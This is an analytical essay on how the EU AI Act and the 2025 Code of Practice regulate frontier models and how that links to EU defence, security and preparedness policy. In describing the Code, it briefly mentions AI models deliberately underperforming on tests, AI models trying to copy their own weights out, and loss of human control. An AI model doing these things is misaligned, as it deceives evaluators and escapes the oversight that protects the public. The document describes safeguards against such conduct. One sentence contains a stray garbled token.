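# Linking frontier AI risk to the EU's defence, cybersecurity and preparedness agenda

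## The EU's rules for powerful AI models and its security strategies of 2024 and 2025

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence chiefly through the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act covers finished products and services, such as software that ranks job applicants. A shorter part covers the AI models that these products and services are built on, and its strictest rules apply to the most capable models, the kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop. Policy papers usually call these frontier models, meaning the most advanced models available or in development at a given time.

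European governments were rearming in the same years. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, cyberattacks and sabotage, and the COVID-19 pandemic drew the EU into fields it had mostly left to national governments and NATO. Between October 2024 and April 2025, a special adviser and the European Commission, the EU's executive, produced four documents on defence, crisis preparedness and internal security.

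Researchers, campaigners and some officials have tried to link the two agendas by presenting oversight of frontier models as a matter of national or European security. In this security framing, they mainly stress deliberate misuse. Someone might use a model to break into a power grid's computers, or to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. If that is the danger, the ministers responsible for police, armies and civil protection have reason to care about the Act, which digital affairs ministers negotiated. The strength of this argument depends on what the Act already requires and which ministries are involved in it.

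### Which models the law covers

The legal category closest to "frontier model" is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A general-purpose model performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different products. Guidance from the European Commission uses training compute as a first test. A model that generates language, or that turns text into images or video, will normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication).

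The systemic-risk group is far smaller. Under Article 51 in the European Commission's consolidated text, it includes models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models so far, so the standard changes as the technology advances. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model needs 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early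 2025, cited an estimate that a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros, and noted that only a handful of companies then developed such models.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Since companies reserve computing power well in advance, they often know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The developer may argue in its notification that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the computation used to train it. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying when it informs the developer. Otherwise, they apply from the day the model met the threshold.

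Computation is easy to count and tracks general ability fairly well, but it is a poor measure of danger. A small model tuned to find software flaws could fall far below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In such cases, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission weighs factors such as test results, the number of users and the tools the model can use. It must also revise the threshold when technical progress requires it. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the official text of July 2026.

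### Systemic risk and the Union market

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, and an annotated copy of the law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, repeats the definition beside the duties that depend on it. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on "the Union market", the EU's single market. That impact must come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer through the companies that build on it to their customers.

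On a close reading of the AI Act, harm to public security counts as one of the ways a model affects the market. This odd framing stems from the EU's treaties, which allow it to legislate only where they give it power. The Act rests largely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market. Legislators relied on the same article for Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026. That regulation's opening recital again puts the functioning of the internal market first among the Act's aims.

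The wording probably excludes little, since an AI-assisted attack that closed hospitals or stopped payments in several countries would affect the market on any reading. The wording matters more for who is responsible, because a law about the market comes from the ministries that oversee markets.

The AI Act included misuse for weapons among its risks from the start. Recital 110, part of the explanatory preamble, gives a long list of examples of systemic risk. The European Commission singles out two of them in its questions and answers: lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, and unintended problems of control over autonomous models. Advocates of a security framing could therefore give more weight to a danger already in the Act instead of adding a new one, which is easier when the concept is so flexible. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act institutionalises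 uncertainty instead of resolving it, and that systemic risk has become a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". This flexibility helps whoever gets to interpret the term, whether a government that wants a short list of catastrophic risks or a campaigner who wants a long one.

### What developers must do

All developers of general-purpose models have some basic paperwork. Under Article 53 in the European Commission's consolidated text they must document how they trained and tested the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

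- The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole Union, whether they arise from the model's development, its release or its use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities.
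- It must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure that holds it, against cyberattack.

The last of these is already a security measure in the ordinary sense, since a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. Open release raises a similar problem. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are exempt from some of the basic paperwork unless the model carries systemic risk. The Commission reasoned that safeguards become harder to enforce once anyone can download the model, so developers may have to reduce the risks before release.

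The reporting duty may not cover everything that police or intelligence analysts would want reported. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under this definition, a developer that catches a hostile state using its model to plan an attack and blocks the account before any harm occurs may have no incident to report.

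Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that turned the Act's general language into a list of specific risks, or propose other means for the Commission to assess. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2026.

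The AI Office is the main supervisor of general-purpose models, while national regulators enforce most other parts of the Act. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, and it sits in the Commission's department for digital policy. An interior ministry worried about a particular model has no regulatory powers of its own under these rules, but it can raise its concerns with the AI Office or work through its government's representatives in the Council.

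The Act also does not generally cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The Commission interprets some duties as applying during that period, including notification and the assessment of risks that stem from development, and it expects developers to start talking to the AI Office early. But those duties concern models that a developer intends to offer in the Union, so they are harder to apply when a company does not offer its most dangerous model to European customers at all.

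### National security stays with the member states

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act leaves national powers over security untouched (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). It also excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. For military and defence uses, *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) bases the exclusion on Article 4(2) and on the special character of defence policy, which public international law governs.

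The exclusion mentions only AI systems, the finished applications, whereas the same article's paragraphs on scientific research and testing before release mention both systems and models. This matters in practice because the Commission's position is that the rules for general-purpose models apply to a model whatever its eventual use. If a company sells a frontier model to the public and an army builds a targeting aid on top of it, the targeting aid is outside the Act, but the company must still meet its four duties for the model. This reasoning would not extend to a model that a ministry built for itself and never put on the market. A court might also read the exclusion more broadly than its wording suggests.

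The drafting of the AI Act's national-security exemption shows how closely governments guard this area. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), an analysis on the constitutional-law site Verfassungsblog, traces the clause to the last stage of negotiations and argues that it contradicts EU case law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that governments escape EU law on national-security grounds only for purely governmental activity, and that EU rules apply once governments place obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches. Governments tried to write a wider exemption into a proposed privacy regulation in 2021, and they succeeded with almost the same words in the AI Act.

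Vogiatzoglou doubts that the clause will change much in practice. Security services often depend on commercial suppliers, and a supplier that serves both police and intelligence agencies would need one version of its system that complies with the Act and another that need not. Data-protection law also still applies in many of these cases. In Vogiatzoglou's view, the exception may be more a display of power than a rule that anyone uses. That seems right for the market in security software, but the exception still shows where governments will resist the Commission.

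The distinction between national security and public security matters here because EU law reaches public security. As Vogiatzoglou describes the Court's account, a threat to national security is serious, specific, and present or foreseeable, while public security concerns the general and permanent risk of disorder or crime. Misuse of AI can fall into either category. The constant risk that criminals will use a chatbot to write malware looks like a matter of public security, while a foreign intelligence service preparing to shut down one country's power grid looks like a matter of national security. Vogiatzoglou notes that both definitions include the same interests and kinds of threat, and that nobody can reliably apply the distinction in advance.

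Advocates of EU oversight therefore have a reason to avoid describing frontier AI as a national security matter. The more firmly a government classes it that way, the stronger its grounds for leaving the subject to its own intelligence services, and the weaker the Commission's claim to it. Appealing to public security is less dramatic but legally safer, because the EU already legislates on terrorism and cyberattacks, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly mentions public security.

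### Which ministers handle the file

National governments vote on EU laws in the Council of the European Union. The Council is legally one body, but ministers meet in ten formations, depending on the subject. Four groups of ministers matter most for frontier AI.

| Ministers | Where they meet | Examples of their files |
|---|---|---|
| Digital affairs | Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council | AI Act; NIS2, the directive on network security |
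| Home affairs | Justice and Home Affairs Council | Policing, counter-terrorism, civil protection |
| Defence | Foreign Affairs Council, in its defence sessions | Military capabilities and missions |
| Finance | Economic and Financial Affairs Council (Ecofin) | Financial stability; DORA, the law on banks' digital resilience |

Digital ministers are responsible for the AI Act and gave it the Council's final approval in May 2024. Many of them also oversee policy on technology companies and economic growth, or work in an economy ministry that does. They hear more often from start-ups about compliance costs than from intelligence services about biological weapons.

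Working parties of diplomats and officials settle most of a text before ministers vote on it. Each official brings instructions from their national government, usually written by the ministry that leads on the file. An interior minister who becomes convinced that frontier models are dangerous therefore has to win over the digital ministry at home, or take the disagreement to the head of government, to influence the country's position on Article 55. Heads of government meet in a separate body, the European Council, which gives political direction but does not pass laws.

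The choice of formation also affects the kind of policy produced. Digital ministers amend market law by qualified majority, together with the European Parliament, so they can impose binding rules on companies. Defence policy generally requires unanimity, and the measures defence ministers can readily produce are joint procurement, research funding and shared plans. Home-affairs ministers are used to giving police agencies new powers and better access to data. Moving a file from digital ministers to defence ministers may make it more urgent but remove the legal means to impose a duty on developers.

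### Four security documents, October 2024 to April 2025

The policy papers that set out the EU's new security agenda do not bind AI companies. They are of interest because they show which dangers were thought worth planning for when the AI Act was already law.

Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, wrote the earliest of these documents at the request of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. *Safer Together* (Niinistö, 2024) found two main gaps: the EU had no clear plan for an armed attack on a member state, and it could not bring all its resources together in a crisis that crossed borders and sectors. The report opens with the dangers of Russian aggression, pandemics, extreme weather, sabotage and broken supply chains. On AI, Vulcan Consulting's summary, also titled *Safer Together*, highlights a call for tools to protect intellectual property in AI, biotechnology and microchip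 manufacturing, which treats AI as an industry at risk of theft.

The report's method was more useful to advocates of AI oversight than that passage was. Niinistö wanted the EU to make better use of intelligence and foresight so that it would not again be surprised by events it should have anticipated. People worried about frontier models could argue for oversight on the same grounds. The European Commission also expected the report to guide both the defence white paper and the Preparedness Union Strategy.

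The white paper, *European Defence Readiness 2030*, followed on 19 March 2025. The Commission and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs wrote it to direct a large rise in military spending. They listed seven areas in which European forces lacked capabilities, one of which combined AI with quantum computing, cyber operations and electronic warfare. The paper treats AI as a tool for armies and a business for the firms that equip them. Its underlying concern is that Europe will have too little military AI or will have to buy it from others. Agreeing with the paper would not commit a defence ministry to any view on how commercial developers should test chatbots.

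The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) followed a week later. It takes an "all-hazards" approach and promises to deal with threats whatever their nature or origin. It has 30 key actions and an annex of 63 actions in all, covering satellites, stockpiles, school lessons, fire-fighting aircraft and household supplies for 72 hours. Neither the main text nor the annex mentions artificial intelligence, general-purpose models or the AI Act, an omission that is more surprising in a plan this broad. A footnote with examples of laws that keep vital services running includes NIS2 and the rules on gas supply but not the AI Act. The closest reference is to "emerging disruptive technologies", in a list of topics for cooperation with NATO.

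The strategy may leave out AI models because they were not seen as a source of crisis in March 2025, or were seen as another department's responsibility. A设计 focus on consequences is a less likely explanation. Emergency planners often care more about consequences than causes, since a hospital without power needs a generator whether a storm or a hacker cut the line, but the strategy repeatedly names causes such as Russia, climate change, pandemics, disinformation and cyberattacks.

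Several of its actions could still cover frontier AI without any change to the text, so a civil-protection ministry could use them to raise the subject. The Commission promised a comprehensive assessment of risks and threats to the EU by 2026, with material from national intelligence services. It also promised joint exercises, a task force with industry, an early-warning system for cyber threats, and a check of all new laws for their effect on preparedness. The text also covers CBRN threats, through medical supplies and emergency reserves, but doesn't link them to AI.

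The last of these documents was ProtectEU, the internal security strategy of 1 April 2025. The European Commission had announced in the preparedness plan that ProtectEU would press governments to put NIS2 and a companion directive on critical infrastructure into national law, since many were late in doing so. Beyond that, ProtectEU is mainly a programme for police and prosecutors. It promised to strengthen Europol, the EU's police agency, and to produce one roadmap for lawful access to data and another on encryption. It treats technology as something that criminals exploit and investigators need. This view is closer to the misuse argument than the white paper's is, because it starts from people who intend harm. However, the remedies concern offenders and their data, and the AI Office remained responsible for supervising model developers.

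### Four kinds of support

A ministry that accepts frontier AI as a security matter still has to decide whether to support access to models, public capacity to test them, funding for European models, or binding duties on developers. These policies differ in who pays and in whether they make developers do anything against their wishes. The ministries in the examples below are invented.

Access means that a government's own defenders can use the most capable models, sometimes before the public does and sometimes through structured access, which is limited to vetted users. For example, an interior ministry might ask an American company to let the country's cybersecurity agency search hospital software for flaws with a model that is not on general sale. In making this request, the ministry takes no position on the AI Act. It may even avoid criticising the company, because access depends on the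 company's goodwill.

Public testing capacity means the staff, computers and secure laboratories a state needs to find out for itself what a model can do. States typically house it in an AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their dangers but usually cannot regulate them. For example, a research ministry might set aside €20 million a year for 60 scientists to measure how much new models help with cyberattacks. Ministers would learn more than they know now, but a developer could decline to cooperate, and a bad test result would not by itself stop a model's release.

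Other ministries will conclude that the main danger is dependence on foreign suppliers, and will want money for European models. An economy ministry might propose public computing centres and guaranteed defence contracts for a domestic developer, arguing that Washington could cut off American models in a crisis. It might also ask for lighter rules so that the domestic company can catch up. The ministry would then be using security to argue against stricter oversight, so a minister's remark that AI is "a matter of security" is hard to interpret without knowing what the minister wants to fund.

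Binding duties are legal requirements on developers, backed by penalties. Article 55 already imposes some, so supporting binding duties may mean defending the existing ones as well as adding new ones. A home-affairs ministry might insist that Article 55 stay intact and that outside experts test whether each new frontier model could help with biological weapons before the model goes on sale in the EU. The ministry would first have to persuade its own government's digital ministry, whose officials negotiate the text, to get that into law.

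## The Code of Practice and the priority given to misuse, 2025

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess those risks but does not list them, so the drafters of the Code of Practice had to decide which risks every such developer should assess and which to leave to the developer's judgement. They made assessment compulsory for four risks. Two of these, CBRN attacks and cyberattacks, were already familiar to interior and defence ministries, though those ministries seem to have had little to do with the choice.

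The AI Office picked independent experts in autumn 2024 to chair four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and AI pioneer, and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they received 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also held workshops with developers and met members of Parliament and national representatives on the AI Board, where governments coordinate their work on the Act. Its account of the consultation does not mention interior or defence ministries. Officials from those ministries may have contributed through their national delegations, but the drafters justified their list of risks by citing the wording of the Act and the existence of other EU laws, not a request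 from any security service.

### Two lists of risks in March 2025

Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, reported that the first draft of the Code treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk because it threatened elections. The second draft referred instead to large-scale manipulation that endangered fundamental rights or democratic values. Both told developers to consider large-scale discrimination. Some researchers understood the Act in the same way. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which surveyed 76 specialists about 27 ways of reducing risk, covered democratic processes and discrimination alongside critical infrastructure and CBRN.

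The third draft, of 11 March 2025, divided the risks into two lists. Appendix 1.1 contained four "selected" risks: cyber offence, meaning help with large and sophisticated cyberattacks; CBRN attacks or accidents; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee or restrain a model that acts on its own. Measure II.3.1 required every developer to assess all four. Appendix 1.2 was a longer list of risks "for potential consideration", including discrimination, loss of privacy, illegal content and harm to democratic processes.

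Measure II.3.1 also required developers to assess any risk on the longer list that they could reasonably foresee their model posing, provided that the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But developers made that judgement themselves, and the drafters' summary described these as risks that companies "may choose to assess". For the four selected risks only, developers also had to define risk tiers, the levels of danger they would use to decide whether a model was acceptable, and make their best efforts to measure progress towards those tiers in numbers.

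The drafters were trying to separate dangers that come with a model's most advanced abilities from dangers that any popular model can cause. A model that can find unknown software flaws is more useful to an attacker than one that cannot, but even a mediocre model can write thousands of biased job references. Cyberattacks and CBRN weapons clearly belong to the first group, which is probably the main reason they became compulsory. The division was not simply between security and rights, because the compulsory risks included loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm, and the longer list included critical infrastructure, major accidents and financial stability.

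### The negotiators' letter

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, signed first. The others included Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for national governments during Spain's presidency of the Council, and current and former members of Parliament from the centre-right, liberal, social democratic and Green groups. They complained that the draft code made it "entirely voluntary" to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they said they had never agreed to. Meyer published the letter in full.

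The negotiators' main legal argument was that the drafters had confused which models face the strictest rules with which risks their developers must assess. A model's capabilities help determine whether those rules apply, but once they do, the negotiators argued, the developer must assess every kind of systemic risk in the Act's definition, which mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole as well as public security. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires platforms subject to its strictest rules to examine a broad range of risks. They added that EU case law reserves the essential rules on a subject for the legislature, so a code of practice could not narrow what Parliament and the Council had agreed.

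The negotiators also made a security argument. They opened with the geopolitical situation and warned that a developer with extreme political positions could facilitate foreign interference or election manipulation. A government worried about Russian influence campaigns could accept this argument as easily as the one about cyberattacks. Advocates of oversight have mostly used security framing to favour a short list of weapons and hacking risks, but it can also support a broader list.

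The drafters replied, in effect, that they had cut the compulsory list to match the definition of systemic risk, which describes such risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the risks left off that list serious, but thought that other laws addressed them better, including the AI Act's rules for finished systems, data-protection law and the Digital Services Act. They kept the longer list so that the Code could accommodate more risks later.

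The drafters' reading is the more natural one for discrimination, because weak models discriminate too. It fits elections less well, because a model's ability to persuade large numbers of people plausibly improves as the model does, and the preamble to the Act names democratic processes among its examples. The definition also mentions fundamental rights, and those words would have little effect if almost no threat to rights could qualify. The appeal to other laws is even weaker for a general-purpose chatbot that slants its answers about an election, because it may fall outside the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and legislators wrote the Digital Services Act with platforms and search engines in mind.

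Benifei told Meyer that pressure from the United States might have played a part, and that it would be naive to expect such concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. American officials were hostile to EU technology law at the time, but there is little direct evidence that they influenced the risk list. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, reported that technology industry bodies objected to the third draft's provisions on copyright, transparency and outside risk assessment, but those objections don't explain why discrimination moved to the second list.

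### What the final text changed

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, hosts a copy of the part on systemic risk, the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter keeps the four compulsory risks, now called "specified systemic risks", but rewrites the procedure for all other risks.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
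|---|---|---|
| Risks that every developer must assess | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | The same four |
| Other risks, such as those to rights and democracy | A list "for potential consideration" | The developer must compile a list from five broad types of risk, then identify which are systemic |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting people's decisions in a way that causes large-scale harm | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, with explicit mention of democratic processes |
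| Risk tiers | Compulsory only for the four | Compulsory for the four; other criteria possible elsewhere if tiers are unsuitable |
| Reports to the AI Office | Unredacted | Unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions |

Measure 2.1 of the final chapter requires developers to consider all five types of harm named in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The chapter's examples include non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and the concentration of power. Developers then test each candidate risk against the rest of the definition, including whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters also added serious infringement of fundamental rights to their list of dangerous model capabilities.

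The negotiators therefore won only a compulsory procedure. A company can compile its list, decide that discrimination is not specific to advanced capabilities, and assess it no further. It must describe how it reached that conclusion in its report to the AI Office (Measure 7.3), and the Office can challenge its reasoning. A company can't exclude cyber offence in this way, because it is one of four risks that companies must always assess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also put those four risks first in its summary of the chapter, followed by a broader expectation to look for others.

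In this way, a security focus can crowd out fundamental rights even if nobody intends it. Testing needs specialists, computing power and weeks of work, and a company will plan first for the tests it knows it must run. Outside testers are likely to build their services around the same four risks. The effect is weakest for elections, because the new definition of harmful manipulation covers much of what the negotiators feared, and strongest for slower harms, such as a model giving slightly worse advice to one group across millions of conversations.

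### How a developer assesses cyber offence

Before a company sells a new model in the EU, such as one that is unusually good at finding software flaws, it writes a Safety and Security Framework under Measure 1.1. The framework sets out how the company will judge and control the dangers of its models. The company must approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on sale.

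Measure 2.1 and Appendix 1.4 require companies to treat cyber offence as a risk, so they need no analysis to identify it. The risk described in the Appendix is that a model would significantly lower the barriers for attackers or increase the damage they could do, for example by finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing the code that exploits them, or running attacks on a larger scale. Under Measure 2.2, the company then develops scenarios. One might describe a criminal gang that uses the model to find a flaw in software shared by several hundred hospitals. Under Measure 3.3, the company traces the path from the model to the harm by working out what the gang would need at each stage and which of those things the model would supply.

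Measure 4.1 requires the company to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one must be a tier the present model has not reached. A low tier might cover models that help a beginner carry out known attacks, and a higher one models that can break into a well-defended network without human help. As an example of an unacceptable tier, the third draft described a model that fully automates attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. For each tier, the framework outlines the safeguards the company would need once a model reaches it. The company must also leave a safety margin, since its tests may have missed something or its safeguards may fail.

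Each company sets these tiers itself. An earlier draft called for a scale comparable between companies, but the drafters removed it in March 2025 because it conflicted with the freedom they had given companies to define tiers differently. Two developers can therefore place the same hacking ability in different tiers, and the AI Office has no common scale for comparing them.

Next the company tests the model, under Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3. Its testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the attackers in the scenarios could, which may mean connecting it to hacking tools or using a version with few safeguards. They must also watch for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. Appendix 3.4 suggests at least 20 business days for most such tests. The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm under Measure 3.4, either in numbers or with a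 rating such as "moderate".

Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well (Appendix 3.5). The company can skip this step if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case it must allow for the extra uncertainty, but it may still go ahead. The company chooses the evaluators. The second draft mentioned the AI Office as a possible evaluator, and after complaints the drafters explained that the Office need not have a role before release. Once the model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to it, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no more dangerous than an earlier one.

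If the company finds the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Measure 5.1 lists possible safeguards, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and monitoring how people use it. The company can also stage access, for instance by admitting only vetted users at first, which is a form of structured access. The chapter does not specify who should vet these users or where they should come from, so the company could follow Measure 5.1 without giving any European cybersecurity agency access to the model.

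The company must also protect the model's weights from theft. Measure 6.1 requires it to set a security goal that names the attackers it is preparing for. These must include insiders (among them AI models trying to copy themselves out) and outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Measure 6.2 and Appendix 4 set out the protections, including a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, background checks on staff and strict limits on access. The minimum list of attackers omits foreign intelligence services, which a defence ministry would probably put first, but a company must add them if it expects them to attack. The third draft's example of the unacceptable cyber tier called for a level of protection that the drafters said did not yet exist.

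Last, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model, including test results and the reasons for releasing it (Measures 7.1 to 7.5). The report is due by the time the model goes on sale. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. The company updates the report if the reasons for release no longer hold, and normally every six months for its most capable models (Measure 7.6). If the model later contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days to report it after learning of the model's involvement. For a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days (Measure 9.3).

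Measure 7.7 makes an exception for national security law. If the United States classified the results of an American company's hacking tests, the company could remove them from the report it sends to the AI Office. The Office may therefore learn less about the most dangerous models as the US government treats frontier models more firmly as a security matter.

The company never needs permission to release the model. Its framework must disclose whether governments have any influence on the decision, but it need not give them any. The AI Office relies on reading the reports critically and stepping in afterwards, so it needs people who can tell a good hacking test from a poor one. In a statement published with the final chapter, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs called for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit and for a team to follow developments at the frontier, which they said nobody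 was assigned to do. Their model for hiring was Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruits from leading AI companies and has no regulation to enforce. The Office did have some practical experience. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reported that the Office was one of three members of an international network of AI safety institutes to run cybersecurity tests on AI agents. The Commission's 2026 plans for cybersecurity and AI included a larger evaluation capacity.

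### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The Safety and Security chapter probably does not affect many of them yet, because its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk.

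Meta is the most prominent American developer that has not signed the Code. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have not signed either. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission applies the same principle to those that leave out a chapter. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must do this for copyright and transparency. Its choice suggests that it found rules on cyberattacks and CBRN weapons easier to accept than rules on copyright. This is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, but it fits the industry's complaints about the third draft.

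### The taskforce and forecasts of dangerous capabilities

The signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to agree on how to apply the Code. At its third meeting, in March 2026, they discussed how to forecast risk. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal that developers should estimate when their future models will exceed the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. Measure 1.1 already required this for each risk with tiers, including the four specified risks. For example, a company that had reached its second cyber tier would have to estimate when it would reach the third, as a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and explain its assumptions.

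The Commission was considering combined forecasts for the whole industry, based on trends in computing power, data and the efficiency of algorithms. These could warn the AI Office that a new level of hacking ability was a year away without revealing individual companies' plans. But each company defines its own tiers, so a combined forecast would need a common description of the ability in question. A developer might also have commercial reasons to predict a late date, and the AI Office could only check the forecast against what later happened.

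The other subject of the March meeting was harmful manipulation, the specified risk closest to the negotiators' concerns. The signatories discussed realistic scenarios for testing it in chatbots, in other companies' applications and in AI agents. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed how information about a model's real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information is especially useful for cyber offence, because attackers may combine a model with tools that no tester thought of.

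After gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), its guidance on the Code's rules about responsibility inside companies. A month later it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

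Under the Code, the frameworks, forecasts and test results go to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential. National authorities under the AI Act may receive reports of serious incidents, but the chapter has no procedure for passing any of this material to interior or defence ministries. A minister who wanted to know when developers expected their models to be able to break into well-defended networks would have to ask the AI Office or the companies themselves.

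## How AI safety organisations made the security case to governments, March 2025 to March 2026

Besides asking the AI Office, a government could hire its own scientists to test what frontier models could do, as Britain had done since 2023. In March 2025 KIRA (the Centre for AI Risks and Impacts), a small Berlin think tank, urged Germany to do the same. Over the next year, other organisations that work on AI safety also appealed to national security, sovereignty and crisis preparedness. Most wanted governments to build expertise or spend money, and few asked for new duties on developers.

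### KIRA's proposal for a German institute

Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* ("Why Germany needs an AI security institute"), started from the rivalry between the United States and China. Both powers, they wrote, expect AI to become central to their economies within a few years and regard it as a technology with military as well as civilian uses. Both therefore support their own AI companies and try to control dangerous development, for example with export bans. Fox and Leicht argued that Germany had no assured place in American plans, and pointed to a paper from the Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, which proposed a coalition of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

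Fox and Leicht's institute would have at most three tasks. It would spot new trends in AI and work out what they meant for policy, advise the government on AI and national security, and do technical research on AI-enabled threats. They ruled out studying AI's effects on society in general and did not want the institute to create new rules alongside the AI Act. They asked for only one of the four kinds of support a ministry might offer, which was public testing capacity.

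They also explained why Germany could not simply rely on others. The AI Office has no mandate for national security, and they thought companies would trust an adviser more readily than a regulator. The American and British institutes might withhold findings that affected their own countries' interests. Even if an ally shared its warnings freely, someone in Berlin would need to understand them and decide what to do. This last point is probably their strongest, because it holds whether or not relations with Washington are good. The point about the AI Office's mandate is legally correct, though it favours national bodies over EU ones.

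For the design, Fox and Leicht drew on Britain's institute, which had more than 100 staff and expected about €60 million a year. They wanted a company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, because it could hire faster than a ministry. In its entry in the federal lobby register, Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2026), KIRA also asks that the institute be exempt from the rule that stops publicly funded bodies from paying staff better than civil servants, and that it eventually have access to classified information. KIRA describes the institute as a scientific body that detects threats to national security, and expressly not as a regulator.

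KIRA sent the paper on 17 March 2025, the day it appeared in the newsletter Tagesspiegel Background. The register lists four recipients: the Chancellery, the Foreign Office, and the ministries then responsible for digital affairs and for the economy. It does not list the interior or defence ministries, although an argument about threats to national security would seem to concern them most. KIRA may have spoken to officials there, since the register does not record every contact, and the Chancellery could have passed the paper on. The choice of recipients also made practical sense, because Fox and Leicht were addressing an incoming government and the Chancellery could influence which ministry would get the institute.

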